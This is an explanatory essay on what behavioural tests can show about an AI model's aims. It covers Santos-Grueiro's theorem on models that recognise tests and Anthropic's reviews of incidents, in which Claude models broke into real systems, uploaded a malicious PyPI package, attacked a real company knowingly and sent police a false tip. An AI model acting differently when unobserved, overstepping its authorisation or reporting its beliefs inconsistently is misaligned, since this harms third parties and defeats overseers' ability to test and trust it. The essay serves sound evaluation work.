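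Knowing that the agent is naive still isn't enough for the analyst to recover what the agent would do with consistent preferences. The table compares the original reward with a made-up alternative.

| | Buying | Exercising | What follows | Advantage of buying over going home | Advantage of exercising over going home, once a member | Best plan with a constant discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
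| Original reward | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise |
| Rival reward | 1 | 14 | −30 | 1 | −1 | Buy and go home |

Both rewards give the agent the same advantages at both decisions, so it behaves the same way even if it chooses somewhat randomly. But the original reward describes someone who would benefit from exercise but is too impatient to do it. The rival describes someone who likes owning the membership and would suffer after exercising. Someone who wanted to help would encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone.

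Skalse and Abate prove that such rivals exist for every reward in nearly any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, unless the agent's weight on rewards one step away equals the constant factor. Here the weight is 0.5 and the factor is 0.9.

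## Wording a safety claim that the evidence supports

A developer who calls a model safe might be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaved well on the tested inputs | It refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests | Accurate records and accurate grading |
| It will behave well on other inputs | It will refuse about 99% of the harmful requests that users send | Tests that cover those inputs, or an assumption that links them to the tested ones |
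| It behaves well because it holds certain concepts or aims | It refuses because it recognises harm | Evidence or restrictions that rule out other structures with the same behaviour |

The third claim doesn't follow from the second, because two structures can behave identically on every input. The second doesn't follow from the third either, since a model that refuses because it recognises harm may fail to recognise it in a language it handles poorly.

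A claim of the second kind can be useful without describing the model's aims. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that its frontier models of summer 2025 pose no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Readers can tell what would count against this claim because it names the models and the outcome, and excludes threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.

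### Tests that a model can recognise

The bounds on violation rates in the previous section assumed that a model treats an input the same way in a test as in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can establish without that assumption. (The paper has also appeared as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*.)

An *alignment hypothesis* describes how the model behaves in every situation, perhaps because of its aims. An *evaluation regime*, E, is a fixed way of testing that can produce only a limited set of conversations. The model may also observe a signal, z, that carries information about whether it is in a test, such as the style of the system prompt. The theorem makes three assumptions:

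1. The evaluator sees the model's behaviour only in conversations that the regime can produce.
2. The model's behaviour may depend on the signal.
3. Two alignment hypotheses imply the same behaviour in those conversations but different behaviour elsewhere.

It concludes that no test within the regime can tell the two hypotheses apart. The proof writes out the probability of a recorded conversation:

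P(conversation) = Σ P(z | E) × Π P(message | earlier turns) × P(reply | earlier turns, message, z)

The sum runs over the possible signals and the product over the turns. The evaluator determines the probabilities of the signals and messages, and the replies have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. Any set of test results is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, however many tests the evaluator runs.

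The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would still hold if the two hypotheses differed only in a rare language and the model could not tell when it was being tested. The signal matters because it makes the usual remedy, testing more kinds of request, ineffective. Suppose an evaluator tests every request that users will ever send, word for word, but always with some sign that it is a test. The tests then include none of the combinations of request and signal that occur in use, so without further assumptions the violation rate in use could be anything from 0 to 100%.

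Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. One always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In tests where every layout had guardrails, the first agent failed in 0.009% of 100,000 episodes and the second in 0.008%. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.4%.

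### Whether the assumptions hold

Every evaluation is finite, so the first assumption holds for any particular regime, although an evaluator can always move to another one.

To show that a language model can satisfy the second, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output the label "refuse" when the system prompt indicated an evaluation and "comply" when it indicated deployment. With the original system prompts, the model chose the right label for every new request. With reworded prompts, it chose the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It gave no valid label in about two-thirds of the 2,880 cases and chose "comply" only once.

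This model shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it. An evaluator could easily expose this model by rewording the system prompt and noticing the invalid answers, but a model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to catch.

The dispute is over the third assumption. A developer could reject it by arguing that nothing in training would teach a model to behave differently outside tests. Santos-Grueiro allows that such constraints could determine behaviour beyond the tested conversations. The developer then needs evidence about training, because the test results fit both hypotheses.

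The paper itself contains the best reply to the theorem, which is that a model can't act on a difference it can't detect. Let V be the largest difference between the probability of any kind of action in tests and in use. Let I be the amount of information, in natural units, that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in, when both are equally likely. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the observations carry no information, V is zero and the test results apply to ordinary use. This supports the second kind of claim but doesn't establish anything about the model's aims.

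Even if I is only 0.02, this bound allows V to be as high as 0.2. A related bound is easier to interpret. If the best possible guesser, shown everything the model sees, could correctly tell tests from use 55% of the time, the frequency of any action could differ between the two by at most 2 × 55 − 100 = 10 percentage points. A violation rate of 1% in tests could then be as high as 11% in use. The bound guarantees a difference below 1 point only if the best guesser is right less than 50.5% of the time.

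An evaluator can show that a particular guesser fails, but not that every possible guesser would. Copying real user requests into a test helps with the opening message, but less with an agent's later observations, which come from files, websites and tools that the evaluator has to simulate.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

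Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July, saying Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it was based only on what Claude said it believed.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated.

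The model attacks when r, the probability it assigns to its target being real, is below a threshold t. If it attacked, either r was low and it misjudged its situation, or both r and t were high and it attacked despite suspecting that the target was real. Its actions are the same in either case, as they were for the two silent medical agents.

Anthropic tried to change r by rerunning the model from points in the transcript with different evidence. In reruns from the point where the model was about to commit to the upload, it said the target might be real in about 11% of runs without signs of a real network and 88% of runs with them. But it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant for the exercise) about 45% of the time either way. If its statements reflected r, then t must have been high.

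The signs may have changed what the model wrote more than what it believed. In reruns from this point and an earlier one, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 17% of the time with the added signs and 10% without them, a difference within the margin of error. The two measures support different conclusions about whether the signs changed r.

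The effect was clearer when Anthropic made a more explicit edit, adding a line stating that the host was live and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. If the model had treated the line only as an order to stop, it would have had no reason to look for a simulation, so the search suggests that its choice depended on whether the upload was real or simulated.

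Anthropic also showed the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems, compared with 1% in the model's reasoning during the incident. Anthropic regards this gap as a sign of biased reasoning.

Part of the gap has an innocent explanation, since the prompt had told the original model that it had no internet access. Suppose an output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. A reader who starts at even odds that the system is real would move to 80%, but one who starts at 5% would move only to 17%. But three independent outputs of this kind would take the second reader to 77%, and the model saw far more than three. The prompt can explain the model's early scepticism but not why it persisted, unless the model thought that one very good simulation could produce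 all the signs of a real system.

The model's answers also changed with how Anthropic asked, so they can't all be honest reports of one stable belief. It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases.

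The evidence from activations was weaker. At 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, but at 44 of these, a tool that translates activations into words described it as real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool can produce false descriptions. To interpret the figure, an analyst would need to know how often the tool describes the environment as real when it is simulated.

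Biased reasoning also blurs the distinction between "it believed" and "it didn't care". If a model decides that its target is simulated because this lets it finish the task, its aims have shaped its belief. That belief could be sincere, but it wouldn't show that the model would have avoided harm if it had weighed the evidence fairly.

### A model that knew its target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 is an easier case. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and it acknowledged in its reasoning that the website and its users were real. When Anthropic asked, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Anthropic then reran the model with different information.

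| Added information | Took any action against the company | Went beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had little effect on whether Opus 4.7 attacked it, but evidence about permission had a large effect. This rules out the explanation that the model attacked because it took the company for a simulation, but doesn't establish that it had formed a considered belief about permission. It questioned ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it always conceded that it had no permission.

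Newer models illustrate the problem described by Santos-Grueiro's theorem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, the two newer models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might leave a real target alone, or they might call any target simulated when this allows them to continue. More runs of the same simulation can't distinguish these possibilities, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from the results.

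Misconfiguration can't explain every incident of this kind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the evaluators had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This count describes what the model did in the tests and doesn't establish what it believed.

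### The false police tip

The same question arises for more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee
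- using link shorteners to evade limits in Claude's tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and considered it significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. These categories describe what Claude did and don't cover what it believed the websites were.

One of the forms collected tips for police about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been asked to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.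 Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

Claude may have taken the form for part of a test, or it may have known the form was real and submitted it anyway. These facts fit both explanations. A model might well invent a witness if it thought it was working with practice material, or if it knew the page was live but treated any form as a suitable example. Claude may also never have considered whether anyone would read the tip.

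An evaluator could investigate by rerunning Claude from just before it submitted the form, with one sentence added.

| Added sentence | If it took the page for a test | If it knew the page was live and thought the form was allowed | If it knew the page was live and ignored what was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is the live public website" | Stops | Submits | Submits |
| "Do not submit forms" | Stops | Stops | Submits |

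The first sentence is useful for the test only if it changes Claude's belief about the page and nothing else. Claude might instead read it as a hint not to submit anything. The evaluator can check by adding the same sentence to a page where a submission is clearly welcome. If Claude doesn't submit there either, the sentence is working as a prohibition.

A model that had never considered whether the page was live might also stop once it learned that it was. Its reasoning before the submission could help distinguish this case from a mistaken belief, but if the reasoning didn't mention whether the page was live, that wouldn't prove the model had no belief about it.

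The evaluator could also measure t directly by telling Claude the probability that the page is live and raising it step by step. If Claude accepts the figure and still submits a false tip at 80%, it tolerates a high risk of misleading the police, whatever it believed about the original page. If Claude stops submitting tips at 5%, and had the same tolerance in July, it must have thought the page had less than a 5% chance of being live when it sent the tip.

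### Assumptions behind internal evidence

Developers who make the third kind of claim often cite evidence from inside the network. In their May 2026 paper, Lin and Liu criticise studies that report a good score instead of stating the assumptions that would make the score evidence of a cause. These assumptions differ from method to method.

| Method | What studies usually report | What the causal claim also assumes |
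|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patched parts include every causal pathway, and the patch activates no dormant one |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features | Turning up a feature changes behaviour | The features are the network's own units, and each stands for one concept |
| Causal abstraction, which matches a network to an algorithm | The two respond alike to interventions | The search found a match in the network and did not create one |
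| Probing with ablation | Removing some units changes behaviour | The concept is confined to those units, and the ablation removes all of it |

The failures of patching in GPT-2 show what can go wrong in the first row. For the second row, Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. An analyst who calls a feature "the model's concept of deception" should therefore consider whether an autoencoder of another size would have found it.

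Their audit checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind a causal claim separately from the score used to support it, not just whether they had a section on assumptions. Five papers did not, three did so in part, and two did so fully. Those two were both mainly critiques of existing methods. None of the ten tested whether an identification assumption was false, although three included some sensitivity analysis. One person did all the coding.

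Two people independently coded the 30 papers in the larger audit. They agreed on 57% of the papers about whether assumptions were disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed on 77% of the papers about whether a score was substituted for assumptions, with a kappa of 0.43. Either 19 or 26 papers made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

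Lin and Liu think that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their argument, because it shows that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. Vague coding rules would produce the same disagreement. Lin and Liu's proposed norm doesn't depend on the counts, though, since any causal claim needs assumptions. It has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association.
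2. If it is about a cause, name the strategy that identifies it.
3. List the assumptions in their own section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could show it to be false, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were wrong.

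Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from a perfunctory checklist. They also exempt papers that make no causal claim. A developer can use the same exemption for a detector that only predicts harmful outputs, but not for the claim that a model refuses *because* it recognises harm, which is causal.

### Claims that a regulator can reject

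*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) applies identification to the law. It covers claims that AI systems make about people, but much of its argument also applies to claims about AI systems.

In their main example, an employer uses a model that predicts how long job applicants would stay. The employer reads a low score as a lack of diligence and rejects the applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but people also leave because of poor conditions or better offers. Let o be everything on record and z the hidden trait. Any assumed relation q between them gives a complete account of the data:

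p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

All these accounts imply the same records, p(o), so we can't tell which one is right from how accurately it predicts them. The same equation describes the third kind of safety claim if we replace diligence with a model's aims and the records with its test results.

Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case" for each claim that supports an important decision. It states the claim, the evidence, the assumptions that exclude other explanations, the uses that the evidence permits and who can suspend those uses. The proposal builds on the EU's AI Act, which addresses assumptions about what the data for high-risk systems measure, and on voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which covers whether a system measures what it is supposed to measure.

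Whoever relies on a claim has the burden of proving it, so an applicant shouldn't have to prove that they are diligent. A developer who cites a model's good aims as grounds for releasing it has to support that claim, and a regulator can reject the claim without showing that the aims are bad.

An assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response. The examples in the last column extend the scheme to AI models.

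| Finding | Response | Example of a claim about a model |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "The model is aligned", with no account of what would make this false |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or don't rely on the claim | "It refuses because it recognises harm", based only on refusal rates |
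| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | "It rarely gives dangerous advice in this hospital's workflow", based on trials there |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the uses affected and reconsider past decisions | "It behaves the same in tests and in use", after an incident shows otherwise |

If several explanations remain, Mukundan and colleagues would have the assessor ask whether the proposed action is justified under each of them.

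### Rewriting an overstated claim

Anthropic's July explanation, simplified, was "Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation." We can rewrite this claim in five steps using the September evidence.

The claim needs to concern one model and one action, such as Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, because "Claude" covers several models that behaved differently. Opus 4.7, for example, recognised its target as real. The claim also has to separate what the model believed (r) from how much risk it would accept (t). It then becomes "Mythos 5 uploaded the package because it thought PyPI was probably simulated, and it would not have done so otherwise."

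In its reasoning, the model described the internet as simulated, but its statements changed with the audience and the question. Signs that the network was real changed what the model said but not how often it acted, while an explicit statement that the host was live stopped the original upload. This evidence supports a claim about how the model responded to different information, but doesn't establish that it acted because it believed the internet was simulated.

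A safety claim should state its assumptions. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with simulated responses, so the claim assumes that the model behaves in these reruns as it did in the incident. The claim also relies on language models to classify the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a consistently harsh or lenient grader would affect every condition.

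A safety claim should list the explanations that the evidence hasn't ruled out. In the PyPI case, the model may have believed throughout that PyPI was simulated. It may have suspected that PyPI was real and continued because it wasn't certain. Or its drive to finish the task may have led it to believe that PyPI was simulated.

**Say what would overturn the claim.** A result counts against the new claim if it shows that weaker evidence than an explicit statement also deters the model. The final version could read:

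> In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading a malicious package, signs that the network was real did not measurably reduce how often it acted outside its sandbox. An explicit statement that the host was live stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. We assume that the reruns resemble the incident and that our automated graders treat all conditions alike. The results do not establish whether the model believed the network was simulated, suspected it was real and continued anyway, or adopted the belief because it allowed the task to continue. We will withdraw our first claim if further reruns show that stronger signs, short of an explicit statement, reduce how often the model acts outside its sandbox.

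This version is longer and less reassuring than the original, but a developer can still act on it. All three rival explanations are reasons to isolate such exercises from the internet and to state plainly which systems are off limits. The right retraining depends on which explanation is correct. A model that misread the evidence needs to judge its surroundings better, one that accepted the risk needs to stop at a lower probability of harm, and one that argued itself into the belief needs to weigh evidence the same way whether or not it favours finishing the task.
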